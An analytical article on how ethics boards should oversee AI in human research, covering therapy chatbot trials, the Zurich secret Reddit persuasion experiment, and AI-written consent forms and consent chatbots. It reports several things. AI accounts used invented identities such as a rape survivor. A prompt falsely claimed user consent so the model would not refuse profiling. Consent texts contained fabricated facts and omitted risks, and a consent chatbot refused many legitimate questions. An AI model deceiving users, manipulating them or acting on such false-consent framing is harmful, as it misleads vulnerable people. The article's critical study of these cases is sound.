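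A board cannot approve a chatbot's sentences in advance, so it has to approve the conditions under which the chatbot produces them. It can ask for the prompt, the exact version of the model, and transcripts of test conversations in which staff play difficult participants, such as someone who mentions suicide, asks for a diagnosis, or tries to talk the chatbot out of its instructions. These tests are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. If testers hold 300 conversations and see no dangerous reply, the true rate could still be about one conversation in 100. At that rate, a study with 2,000 conversations might include about 20 with a dangerous reply, and more if real participants are harder to handle than the testers were.

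Researchers can also limit the topics the AI discusses, for example by instructing the model to avoid medical advice or having a second program check each reply before the participant sees it. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, found that the most common technical safeguard was further training on selected material, which 12 studies used, often along with carefully written prompts. Such training and prompts make a bad reply less likely but cannot block one. The review also found that studies varied considerably in how fully they described their safety measures, which makes it hard for a board to learn from what other teams tried.

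For anything that gets past the safeguards, the board needs to know which staff will read the conversations, how soon, and what they will do in an emergency. Reading every message before the participant sees it gives the most protection, but few teams could do that for thousands of conversations.

Researchers who change models during a study should go back to the board, even if the prompt stays the same. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used six models from four companies to argue with people about British policy. On average, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders in the same experiments, while others made far less accurate ones. A team that switches models partway through may therefore expose later participants to many more falsehoods. Because companies update and withdraw models on their own schedule,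 researchers should name a fixed version in their application and explain what they will do if it is withdrawn.

False statements are a problem even in studies that seem safe. The AI persuaders made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. In older misinformation experiments, everyone reads the same fabricated article, so one debriefing sheet can correct it, but a chatbot may tell each participant something different. Wardle and colleagues doubt that the usual debriefing is adequate for such conversations. A board could ask the research team to check each transcript and send each participant corrections to the false claims they were told. This would be laborious by hand, but a second model could help.

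### Therapy chatbots

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot shows what it takes to meet these conditions. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and their colleagues at Dartmouth College recruited 210 people across the United States with depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to have access to Therabot, a chatbot the team had been developing since 2019, and the other 104 to go without it during the trial. Dartmouth's review board, the Committee for the Protection of Human Subjects, approved the study, and the participants knew they were writing to software.

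For the first four weeks the app prompted people to talk about how they felt, and for the next four they could start conversations themselves. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among participants with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about body image and weight fell by 19% in the eating disorder group. Jacobson compares these results to those of good outpatient therapy, but the trial had no group in outpatient therapy. The control group did not use the app, so some of the improvement may have come from regular attention or from expecting to feel better.

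The team had tested earlier versions of Therabot and found that more than 90% of its replies followed good therapeutic practice. That rate was high enough to begin a supervised trial but would be poor for an unsupervised one, because someone who received 200 replies could get nearly 20 that a therapist would not endorse. During the trial, if the software detected signs of suicidal thinking, it showed a button that connected the person to emergency services or a crisis line. Staff also checked the conversations and were ready to contact participants. Participants used the app for an average of about six hours each, more than 600 hours in total.

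Staff stepped in 28 times. In 15 cases they were worried about a participant's safety, for example because of suicidal thoughts, and in 13 the chatbot had responded inappropriately, for example by giving medical advice. Heinz said the team did not see such problems often. For a board, though, 28 interventions among 106 people is a lot, even if several involved the same person. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, which describes a 2026 pilot of another therapy chatbot, says the Therabot trial had no adverse events. That can be accurate despite the interventions, because a harmful reply that staff catch in time may never become an adverse event. A board that asks only about adverse events will not hear of those replies, and will not know what would happen without staff monitoring.

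Smaller studies have used similar safeguards and reported fewer problems. In the student pilot, therapists could monitor the exchanges, and the software flagged any mention of self-harm or abuse for human follow-up. It raised no alerts about harmful content. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, another 2026 pilot, 8% of participants set off an automatic alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that nobody needed a call. Although quick for a research office, a two-hour review is slow for a person in immediate danger, so the crisis button matters too. Neither result shows how many warning signs the software missed. Staff would have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations to find out.

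It also matters who reviews the chatbot's replies. The Dartmouth team built the chatbot, ran the trial and judged the replies. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, a 2026 study of software that monitors therapy chatbots, argues for continuous independent oversight. A board could ask for this in a large trial, much as drug trials have outside committees that review incoming data.

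A newer trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT, or to assessments alone. Unlike Dartmouth's trial, it can separate the effect of a specialised chatbot from the effect of having any chatbot to talk to. But researchers who send participants to a commercial product may not be able to see the conversations or add a crisis button. The board should ask how they will protect the people in that group, who may be just as unwell as the others.

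### AI interviewers

AI interviewers seem safer than AI therapists because they only ask questions. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, used an AI interviewer to hold two-hour spoken interviews with 1,052 Americans. They used the transcripts to build simulations of the participants. The simulations reproduced participants' survey answers about 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. Stanford's review board had approved the protocol, and the participants had consented.

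The AI interviewer followed a script adapted from an existing sociological project and generated its own follow-up questions. A board could therefore approve the topics and their order in advance, but not the follow-ups. The script began by asking people to tell the story of their life, which for some includes abuse, bereavement or crime, and a clumsy follow-up could hurt them. The simplest protection is a clear way to skip a question or stop. Participants may find this easier to use with a machine because they need not worry about offending it.

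If a participant tells an AI interviewer that a child is in danger, the disclosure may sit in a file for weeks until somebody reads it or a program flags it, whereas a human interviewer would know at once. Researchers in some places have a legal duty to report such disclosures, so the board should decide beforehand how quickly a person will see them.

An AI interviewer can also make promises, as Anthropic's did when it gave an assurance about attribution to people whose transcripts the company later published. Participants can reasonably take such an assurance as coming from the researchers. Boards should therefore treat anything the chatbot says about confidentiality, payment or withdrawal as part of the consent form and have the researchers set that wording in advance, even if the rest of the interview is unscripted.

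### Koko's test of AI-written support

Koko is a nonprofit online service where people in distress receive messages of support from other users. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that the service had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help support about 4,000 people. The model drafted replies, which the volunteers could edit or send unchanged. Morris reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than messages people wrote alone, and that response times fell by half. He also wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them, and that Koko had withdrawn the feature.

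Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on people in distress without telling them. Morris replied that users had chosen to use the feature and that everyone knew about it while it was running. He also thought the work would have been exempt from consent requirements. But Koko had not asked for formal consent to a study, and no review board had looked at the plan.

Koko was probably outside the Common Rule, like most private organisations that test their own products. A federally funded university running the same test to learn whether AI-written sympathy works would have needed a board's decision. The board might well have allowed it, since a volunteer saw every draft, which is more supervision than Therabot had. But it would have asked what happened if a volunteer approved a bad draft, and whether recipients as well as senders understood that a model might have written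 the messages. Even people who knew the feature existed had not necessarily agreed to take part in an experiment with it.

### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

The participants in the next study did not know that they were in a study or that they were talking with an AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, according to Ho (2025). People post an opinion there for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, as The Decoder reported.

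The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, explains how the system worked. A program picked out posts that the models could answer and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. Models then wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose the best in a knockout contest, and an account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes so that it would not look automatic. In one condition, a further model first read the person's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The draft compares how often each kind of reply earned a delta:

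| Kind of reply | What the model had to work with | Share earning a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 17% (12–23%) |
| Personalised | The post and guesses about its writer | 18% (13–25%) |
| Community style | The post, plus training on past winning replies | 9% (5–14%) |
| Human baseline | Ordinary replies by forum users | 3% (2–3%) |

The models clearly did better than the average user. The profiling, the most intrusive part of the design, made no measurable difference. The figures come from only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts answered, because the researchers left out posts that were later deleted. If people who felt badly treated were more likely to delete their posts, the results underrepresent the people a board would worry about.

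The accounts used invented identities to make their arguments. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape. Another wrote "as a Black man" in criticism of Black Lives Matter, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Others posed as a trauma counsellor and as a patient who had received poor care abroad.

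The researchers said they read every comment before it appeared to make sure it was harmless, so an unpredictable model can't be blamed for what was posted. This was the strongest form of human monitoring a board could ask for, and the false rape story still passed. The researchers later argued that none of the comments supported harmful positions, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, but The Decoder describes one comment arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. Checking by hand protects participants only if the person checking has rules about what to reject, and a board should see those rules.

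### What the ethics committee advised

The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had seen the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies in a project on reducing political polarisation. It called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

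The researchers told the participants nothing until afterward, and they broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. They could do so because the committee's opinions are recommendations without legal force. Swiss law requires approval from an official committee for research on diseases and the human body, but not for an experiment on political argument. Even so, the draft paper says that the university's ethics committee "approved" the study, although the committee had asked for changes.

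The researchers also changed the design. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the announcement that made the affair public, the forum's volunteer moderators wrote that the committee had considered arguments based on people's values. The researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. They had also mentioned a provision that let them submit a group of studies before settling the details of each. The moderators thought this invited abuse, and the outcome supports them. Under the Common Rule, an American team would have needed its board's approval before changing the design.

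The researchers also gave the models misleading information. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published a prompt stating that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so the profiling model need not worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers presumably wrote this to stop the model from refusing. Boards have good reason to read the prompts, since they would notice a sentence like this immediately.

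### Whether the experiment needed secrecy

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025 and offered a serious defence. They argued that users of this forum come for arguments, since they ask strangers to change their minds, and that telling them a machine had written the argument would have made the study unfeasible. They also argued that earlier experiments relied on paid volunteers who knew they were being watched, and so may be a poor guide to how people behave in ordinary life. Since propagandists could secretly use the same technology, the researchers thought the public needed to know how well it works.

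The American conditions for waiving consent did not bind the researchers, but they are a fair test of the argument. The first is that the risk be minimal. The university thought it was, even after the complaint, and people on a debating forum expect sharp disagreement from strangers, some of whom lie. But Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* that posing as a trauma therapist would probably take the study out of the low-risk category. She admitted that she might not have foreseen this had she been on the committee. Because reviewers can miss such a risk, a board has reason to ban invented identities when it approves a study, or at least to require a list of them.

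The waiver also requires that the research be impracticable without it. The researchers are right on the narrow point that nobody can announce AI accounts to users and still measure how those users react to accounts they don't suspect. But the team could have asked the moderators, who speak for the forum and have helped other researchers. The moderators say they would have refused, but a refusal does not make asking impracticable, just as a patient's refusal of surgery does not make it impracticable to seek consent. Hurst compares the moderators to a school's administration, which researchers ask before they approach the pupils.

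Researchers could have kept some of the surprise by, for example, inviting forum members to join a study lasting several months and telling them that some replies might come from AI, but not which. Participants would probably have been more suspicious than usual at first, and it is uncertain how much this would have distorted the results. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive, but Morris thought disclosure had spoiled Koko's messages. People may accept a good argument from a machine more readily than they accept sympathy from one. Users of a forum that bans AI might also ignore a labelled reply, which a survey of paid volunteers would not reveal.

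The profiling is harder to defend as necessary, since two of the three conditions did not require guessing anyone's ethnicity or politics. The team needed the profiles to learn whether profiling helps, but it could have asked volunteers to share their posting history for that purpose, as it falsely claimed in the prompt to have done.

People should also learn the relevant facts afterward whenever appropriate, and Hurst would also let them withdraw their data. The researchers disclosed the study to the moderators, along with a list of accounts, but most users heard about it from the moderators on April 26. By then the draft results were already circulating.

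### What studies with consent have found

The defence also depends on how much the secret experiment added to what researchers could learn openly. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people who had chosen to take part in online studies, and recorded 18,978 conversations. AI shifted participants' views on policy more than ordinary people, professional canvassers or elite debaters (including four world champions) did. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with AI gave about 15 pence more, on average, than those who had talked with canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

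Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 people and found that AI raised the share who signed real petitions by almost 20 percentage points. They found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. This partly supports the Zurich team's doubts about earlier experiments, since a shift on a questionnaire may be a poor predictor of what people will do, though a delta is also only a statement that one's view has changed. The study also shows that researchers can study real actions with consent.

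Consent also has a practical advantage, because it lets researchers go back to participants later. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same policies five to ten months after their conversations, the effect of talking with AI had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. This decline is probably more important for judging the threat to public debate than anything in the Zurich results, which don't show whether users kept their new views after awarding a delta.

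Participants in the studies with consent were paid, had agreed to a conversation, and typically stayed for about 14 minutes in the policy experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not opt in may respond differently. The Zurich experiment therefore did show something that was hard to learn otherwise, mainly that AI accounts could argue on a busy forum for months without users complaining that they were machines, although Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms. This seems too small a gain to justify deceiving people about rape and trauma, particularly as a study with honest generic replies could have answered most of the question.

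Some critics would reject even that version because it could weaken trust in the forum. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, asked whether people would still trust that they were talking with humans. Even users who never encountered one of the accounts now have reason to doubt the moving stories they read there. A board that looks only at risks to individual participants could easily miss this harm, although the Common Rule's clause on long-range effects would not stop it from considering harm caused by the study itself.

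### Who answered for it

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The committee replied that it had no legal power to do so, and it thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate given the importance of the findings and the minimal risks. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. After the moderators' announcement, Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers, who had at first defended the study, then decided not to publish it and apologised. Their draft remains available because Retraction Watch kept a copy.

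It was hard to establish who was responsible for the experiment. The committee could not stop it. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterward, and that none of its staff or students were working on it at the time. On this account, the researchers alone were responsible, but they stayed anonymous, and the university declined to name them, citing privacy. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation when she spoke to Swissinfo, partly because she did not know whether the university or individuals had carried out the research.

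An American board would have had more power, but only while the researcher remained under its authority. Approval applies to a study at a particular institution, and a researcher who leaves for a private company with no federal funding may be able to continue the study without any board. Universities could close part of this gap by telling departing researchers in writing that an approval ends when they leave, and by asking journals to check with the committee named in a paper, since a phone call to Zurich would have revealed what "approved" meant in that case.

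The faculty's committee has promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before future experiments. Wardle and colleagues take the university's quick response as a sign that institutions will not tolerate this kind of research. Coordination would have mattered in this case, because the moderators would have refused. But the committee had already advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules, and they ignored that advice. Future teams can do the same unless the university makes such advice binding.

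## What participants are told about AI, and AI's part in obtaining consent

The Reddit users in the Zurich experiment did not know about the AI until the experiment was over. In most other AI studies, people sign a consent form first, and boards have recently begun to specify what information about the AI the form must include. This is difficult because a language model may change partway through a study, and even its makers cannot fully explain why it gives a particular answer.

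However, people can consent without a full explanation, as they do when they join drug trials even though nobody knows exactly how the drug works. To decide, they need to know what will happen to them, what could go wrong and how often. The Dartmouth team could have told participants that up to one in ten of its therapy chatbot's replies fell short of good practice in earlier tests, without explaining what produces a bad reply. If nobody has measured the error rate, researchers can say so in the consent form.

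Later changes to an AI system cause more trouble, because people agree to the version that exists on the day they sign. For all nonexempt research on people, Columbia University (2026) requires researchers to seek consent again when new information may affect participants' willingness to continue. This rule can work for AI if researchers test each new version before participants use it. They need new consent for a version that gives wrong medical advice twice as often, but not for one that is only friendlier.

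### What boards want in the form

The University of Washington has one of the fuller lists of what participants must be told, though it applies only to certain research in the university's health system. Researchers must say what the AI does in the study, whether it is fixed or keeps learning, and whether a person reviews its output before it influences a decision. They also explain whether anyone will reuse, share or sell the data, whether participants would get part of any profit, and what researchers cannot remove from the model if someone withdraws.

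Rutgers' *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2025), released in January 2026, also gives sample sentences for each part of a consent form. It recommends a sixth-grade reading level (about age eleven). The samples include a warning to participants that an AI system that learns may respond differently to them than to others, and a statement of whether the company behind the tool will keep the data. Rutgers makes the lead researcher responsible for reading the company's terms and checking that any promise of anonymity is true.

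Sample consent wording saves researchers work, but copying it unchanged may mislead participants. One of Rutgers' samples describes privacy as the main risk in studies involving AI. That is probably right for interviews with nurses about staffing, but in a trial of a therapy chatbot the main risk is a harmful reply. Rutgers does tell researchers to adapt the wording to their own study.

Boards can also ask for too much disclosure. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs' *Guidance for Human Subjects Research Using AI* (2026) calls for researchers to tell participants if AI interacts with them, handles their identifiable information, adds to their risks or created the study's measures. A psychologist who drafted a questionnaire with a chatbot and then corrected it would have to mention this, although it makes little difference to the person answering and takes attention away from the disclosures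 that matter.

So far, too little disclosure has been the more common fault. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (Su, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined the consent forms of 114 trials involving AI registered on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The forms for 66 trials (58%) did not disclose the type of AI or its use. Only 34 registry entries left out the AI method, so many researchers had left information out of their consent forms that they had given the registry. Su and colleagues collected the forms in June 2025, before Rutgers and Washington issued their guidance, and participants may have signed later versions.

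### Rewriting one vague sentence

Hala Sun, who evaluates teaching at Michigan State University, wanted to analyse student surveys with ChatGPT. According to her account in the university's *Navigating the IRB Process for Generative AI Research*, she wrote in her first consent form that responses "may be analyzed using AI-based tools." The university's information technology reviewers prompted her to revise it. In the final version, she named ChatGPT and its maker, explained that she would remove identifying details before the analysis, and quoted OpenAI's promise not to train models on data from her type of subscription.

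This was a large improvement, but the form still had gaps. It named two encryption standards, which few students could assess, but did not state whether a person would check the themes ChatGPT found. Students could only click "Agree" or "Disagree" for the study as a whole, so anyone who wanted to answer the survey but keep their answers out of ChatGPT had to decline the whole study.

Suppose the team interviewing forty nurses started from the same vague sentence and planned to use a model under a university contract. An adequate replacement might read:

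| Wording | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "We will use a language model called X, run by the company Y, to sort what you say into themes." | The nurse learns which tool the team will use, what for, and that a company will receive her words. |
| "A researcher will check every theme against your transcript." | She knows that a person can correct the model's mistakes. |
| "We will take out your name first, but someone who knows you might still recognise your story." | The team avoids promising anonymity that it cannot guarantee. |
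| "Y will delete the text after 30 days. Our contract forbids it to train its models on your words." | She can judge how long the risk of a leak at the company lasts, and whether future models will learn from her. |
| "The model will stay the same throughout the study." | She knows that the system she agrees to is the one the team will use. A team that cannot promise this should explain how it will tell her about changes. |
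| "If you withdraw before 1 March, we will delete your transcript and have Y delete its copy. After that, we cannot take your answers out of our results." | She has a deadline and knows what withdrawal achieves. |
| "If you would rather we did not use AI on your interview, tell us and a researcher will sort it instead." | She can refuse the AI without leaving the study. |

The new wording is about 120 words long and does not explain how a language model works. The team could drop the last offer if coding by hand were impracticable, but it would then have to tell the nurses that taking part means accepting the AI.

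### Withdrawing from a trained model

The deadline in the example is possible because nobody trains a model on the interviews. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers a little for each piece of text, and many texts affect the same numbers. The finished model therefore contains no separate record of one nurse that the team could delete. Retraining without her data may be affordable for a small project but is not feasible for a large commercial model. Rutgers offers this wording for studies that do train a model on participants' data: "Once used to train AI, data typically cannot be withdrawn."

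All 114 consent forms that Su and colleagues examined guaranteed the right to withdraw, but 51 did not say what would then happen to the person's data. In 30, the researchers promised to destroy it, and in 29 they said they would keep using what they had already collected. Only four let participants choose. Even a promise to destroy the data could mislead participants if the team had already trained a model on it.

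Researchers could wait a few weeks after collecting the data before they start training a model, and tell participants that this period is their last chance to have all their data removed. They could also ask participants whether their data may be used for training as a separate question from whether they will join the study. Some people would refuse the training, leaving a smaller and perhaps less representative dataset, so a board may have to accept a single question when the purpose of the research is to build the model.

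### Language models as writers of consent forms

Researchers also use language models to write the forms. In *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral 8x22B the protocols of four studies at a Massachusetts medical school and had it write the opening summary of key information that the Common Rule requires. Eight evaluators, two per study, compared its summaries with ones people had written. The two sets did not differ significantly in accuracy or completeness. The model's summaries scored 91% for understandability, against 67% for the human-written ones. Their average reading grade was also lower, at 7.95 against 8.38, but that difference could easily be chance.

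The comparison favoured the model. Shi and colleagues scored the summaries with the same published checklist they had used to write the model's instructions. The evaluators were coauthors of the paper, and no prospective participant read the summaries.

A larger test found a more serious problem, with invented information in 27% of the consent texts a model wrote and in none of those doctors wrote. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent* (2026) compares texts for 70 rheumatology patients at a Beijing hospital. Three specialists, who did not know which texts came from the model, DeepSeek-V4-pro, gave its texts a median score of 60 and the doctors' 50. The model's texts were also slightly harder to read. These patients were consenting to treatment rather than research, but an invented fact would matter at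 least as much in a trial. A board that judged such a form by its general quality might approve it without noticing the invented information.

Simplifying a text can also weaken it. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026), a review of consent to surgery, reports that GPT-4 lowered the median reading grade of consent forms at 15 American medical centres from 13.9 to 8.9. But in a Korean study of liver surgery, reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower after a model shortened the sentences. None of the review's studies of documents showed that patients understood more.

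Asking people whether they understand is not a good enough test. In one survey, over 80% of people who read GPT-4's summaries of cancer trials reported better understanding, according to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026). *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, by Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), compared such reports with a test. In it, 334 American adults each received one of three consent forms for the same stroke trial and then answered 14 factual questions. About 95% felt well informed, yet on average they got more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

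Readers of the original 21-page form, which a drug company had used in a real trial, answered 66% of the questions about the study correctly. Readers of a 14-page version in plain language scored 79%, and readers of a three-page version scored 69%. People wrote and edited the 14-page version with help from a health-literacy firm. A model told to make a form as short as possible would probably cut too much. Someone should check every statement in a model's draft against the protocol, and researchers should then test the draft by asking readers questions about the study.

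### Chatbots that explain a study

Unlike a consent form, a chatbot can answer questions. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Inform the uninformed*, built a chatbot called Rumi that took people through a consent form section by section. They randomly assigned 238 people in an online survey study to use Rumi or read an ordinary form. Rumi's users scored 61% on a comprehension test, compared with 46% for the form's readers. Rumi's users asked 449 questions, and it answered 389 of them.

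Rumi's users also spent an average of 7.75 minutes on the process, while the others spent 1.24 minutes on the form. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from slowing people down, which a form with a timer on each page could also do. A third group using such a form would have shown how much the conversation added.

*Using a chat-based informed consent tool in large-scale genomic research* (Savage, LoTempio and colleagues, 2023) describes a consent chatbot used in a study of rare genetic diseases. The chatbot followed a fixed script that the board had approved line by line, and families replied by pressing buttons. Families who chose it took a median of 44 minutes, compared with 76 for a conversation with staff, and more than a third finished outside staff hours. About 96% of the 59 people who took a quiz on the study passed, but they had two attempts at each question and saw an explanation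 after a wrong answer. Staff did not give the quiz to families who talked to them instead, so nobody knows whether the chatbot explained the study better or worse than a person.

A fixed script avoids invented answers but can't handle questions its writers didn't expect. *RESPECT* (Giorgi, Ryan and Kim, 2026) describes a compromise tried at Stanford, a chatbot that uses a language model but searches approved study documents before it answers, with a separate filter to block questions outside its scope. In a test with 100 questions it should refuse, the chatbot refused 97%, compared with 90% for GPT-4 with the consent form in its prompt. But it answered only 69% of 36 legitimate questions, while GPT-4 answered all of them. The chatbot also avoided giving the exact payment, which prospective participants are entitled to know.

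A chatbot's refusal to answer does little harm if a staff member can answer promptly instead. But if the chatbot has replaced the staff, a person who gets no answer to a third of reasonable questions is worse off than with a researcher who answers patiently. Giorgi and colleagues intend their tool as a supplement and have not yet tested it with participants.

Somewhat more evidence comes from medical treatment. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials in which patients who used AI tools understood the risks of a procedure better than those who relied on a doctor, or felt less anxious afterwards. In a study of vasectomy, consultations took 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6, though the doctors themselves judged how well patients understood. Patients can usually assume that their doctor wants what is best for them, but a researcher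 also wants to recruit enough participants. The main objection to consent chatbots is based on that second motive.

### Whether to ban AI from obtaining consent

In *AI’s Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use*, Jennifer Bard, a law professor at the University of Cincinnati, argues that the United States should ban persuasive AI from research consent until someone finds a way to control its influence. Researchers may not put undue influence on people, and boards enforce this rule partly by approving recruitment and consent materials in advance. She argues that boards can't do this for an AI that adapts to each listener, because they can't know what it will say. It might appear to one person as a famous scientist and to another as a film star, or copy the listener's way of speaking. Companies have a strong incentive to use such methods, since slow recruitment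 delays profitable drugs.

Some evidence supports her. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people more effectively than professional canvassers did, though the topics were policy and charity, not medical research. TU Braunschweig's *New paper* (2026) describes an experiment using the documents of an early cancer trial. Researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a standard consent text, a neutral one and one that gently encouraged people to enrol. The encouraging text stressed close monitoring and the value of contributing to science, but left out the risks of bleeding and heart rhythm problems, which the other two included. A reviewer looking only for false statements could have missed the omission.

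Evidence that such wording changes decisions is weaker. For *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting* (2026), Chuan, Tang and colleagues told GPT-4o to encourage participation in clinical trials while answering common questions. They showed 440 people either its answers or those from hospital websites. Attitudes improved by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale with the AI's answers and by 0.13 with the hospitals'. But only 16% of those shown the AI's answers became willing to join a trial, compared with 18% of those shown the hospitals'. The answers were fixed texts of about 50 words, so the experiment did not test the adaptive conversation that Bard fears most.

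The AI's answers improved attitudes more among Black participants and people aged 65 or over, though the older group had only 21 people. Chuan and colleagues find this promising because trials recruit too few people from both groups. Bard would see a danger in this result. She notes that companies already market AI as a way to recruit more diverse participants, and that many experts think reluctance to join often reflects a reasonable distrust of a health system with a history of discrimination.

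The best reply to Bard is that boards do not control what human recruiters say either. They approve the consent form but, as Emanuel and colleagues point out, cannot review the conversation around it. In the genetics study, staff talked to families without a set script. A tired researcher with ten people still to enrol may rush through the risks without anyone finding out. *Augmenting research consent* (2024) argues that a language model could explain a study in simpler terms, let people go at their own pace, and leave a transcript that others could check for errors or manipulation.

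This reply is convincing about what is possible, but the transcripts protect people only if someone independent reads them. They also create a new privacy problem, because people will tell the chatbot about their health before they have agreed to join a study. A board should require the research team to delete the transcripts of people who decline, or to ask their permission to keep them. A biased instruction to a chatbot also does more damage than one pushy recruiter, because it affects everyone who uses the chatbot.

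On present evidence, Bard's ban is justified for systems that tailor their appearance or arguments to win agreement, but it goes too far if it also covers a chatbot that answers questions from an approved form. A board could read such a chatbot's instructions, forbid any meant to recruit participants, as the Braunschweig researchers recommend, and require a person to be available. It could also compare enrolment rates among people who used the chatbot and people who talked to staff. If the chatbot raised enrolment without improving comprehension, the board would have reason to suspect persuasion.

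None of these studies randomly assigned people considering a real trial to have it explained by a generative chatbot or by a researcher, and then compared what they understood and decided. Such a study would do the most to settle the argument. It should include a third group who get both, because a chatbot that prepares people to question a researcher may work better than either alone.

### Unread forms and terms of service

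Better wording about AI helps only people who read it. In a study that Xiao and colleagues cite, 65% of people spent less than 30 seconds on an online consent form of more than 800 words. Only 16 of the 114 AI trial forms that Su and colleagues examined were both short enough to read in ten minutes and easy enough for most adults. Every new disclosure makes a form longer unless researchers cut something else, and the standard legal paragraphs that many institutions require are the obvious thing to cut first.

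Terms of service give people even less protection. Sun's form referred students to OpenAI's policies, so a student who wanted all the details also had to read a company's web page. Many online services give users only such a page. Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers text with people in distress, gave its users a link to its terms. It shared anonymised conversations with academic researchers and with Loris.ai, a company it had created, which used them to train AI for customer service.

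*Politico* reported the arrangement in January 2022, and a public outcry followed. Within three days, the charity stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete what it had received. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) quotes Danah Boyd, a former chair of the charity's board, who had known that nobody would read the terms and admitted that texters "were not consenting to be studied".

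Tim Reierson, a former volunteer, objected that the charity had treated acceptance of its terms as if it were informed consent to research. Researchers seeking consent have to explain the study and let people refuse without penalty. Someone thinking of suicide cannot sensibly weigh a contract before asking for help, and might lose the service by refusing it.

Eysenbach, who edits the journal that published a paper on the charity's data sharing, agrees that a link to terms does not necessarily amount to informed consent. He replies that research on de-identified data often needs no consent, and that the academics had to get a review board's approval instead. This is a fair defence of the academic projects, since a board could weigh the risks that texters had no real chance to consider, but it does not extend to Loris. Eysenbach also recommends that companies set up independent ethics boards,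 and praises the charity for appointing a committee of outside experts. However, the committee members who wrote the paper were apparently never consulted about Loris.

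## Whether releasing a frontier model is an experiment on the public

Most people accept only terms of service before they use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These products run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and companies can release a new one without a review board's approval. Some critics think that approval should be required because they see the release as an experiment on every user. Others would rather rely on safety testing, product law or the courts.

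### Why critics call it an experiment

Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, calls generative AI an extreme case of "unregulated experimentation-as-innovation" in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology). She connects it to the software industry's habit of "continual beta", in which companies release unfinished products and watch in real time how people use them. Some companies have done this to people with little power to refuse, such as refugees whose camps became test sites for biometric and payment systems. Generative AI extends the practice to almost everyone, since developers are building it into software that people can hardly avoid. Taylor wants regulators to count digital testing as experimentation and to stop assuming that an experiment affects only one visible group.

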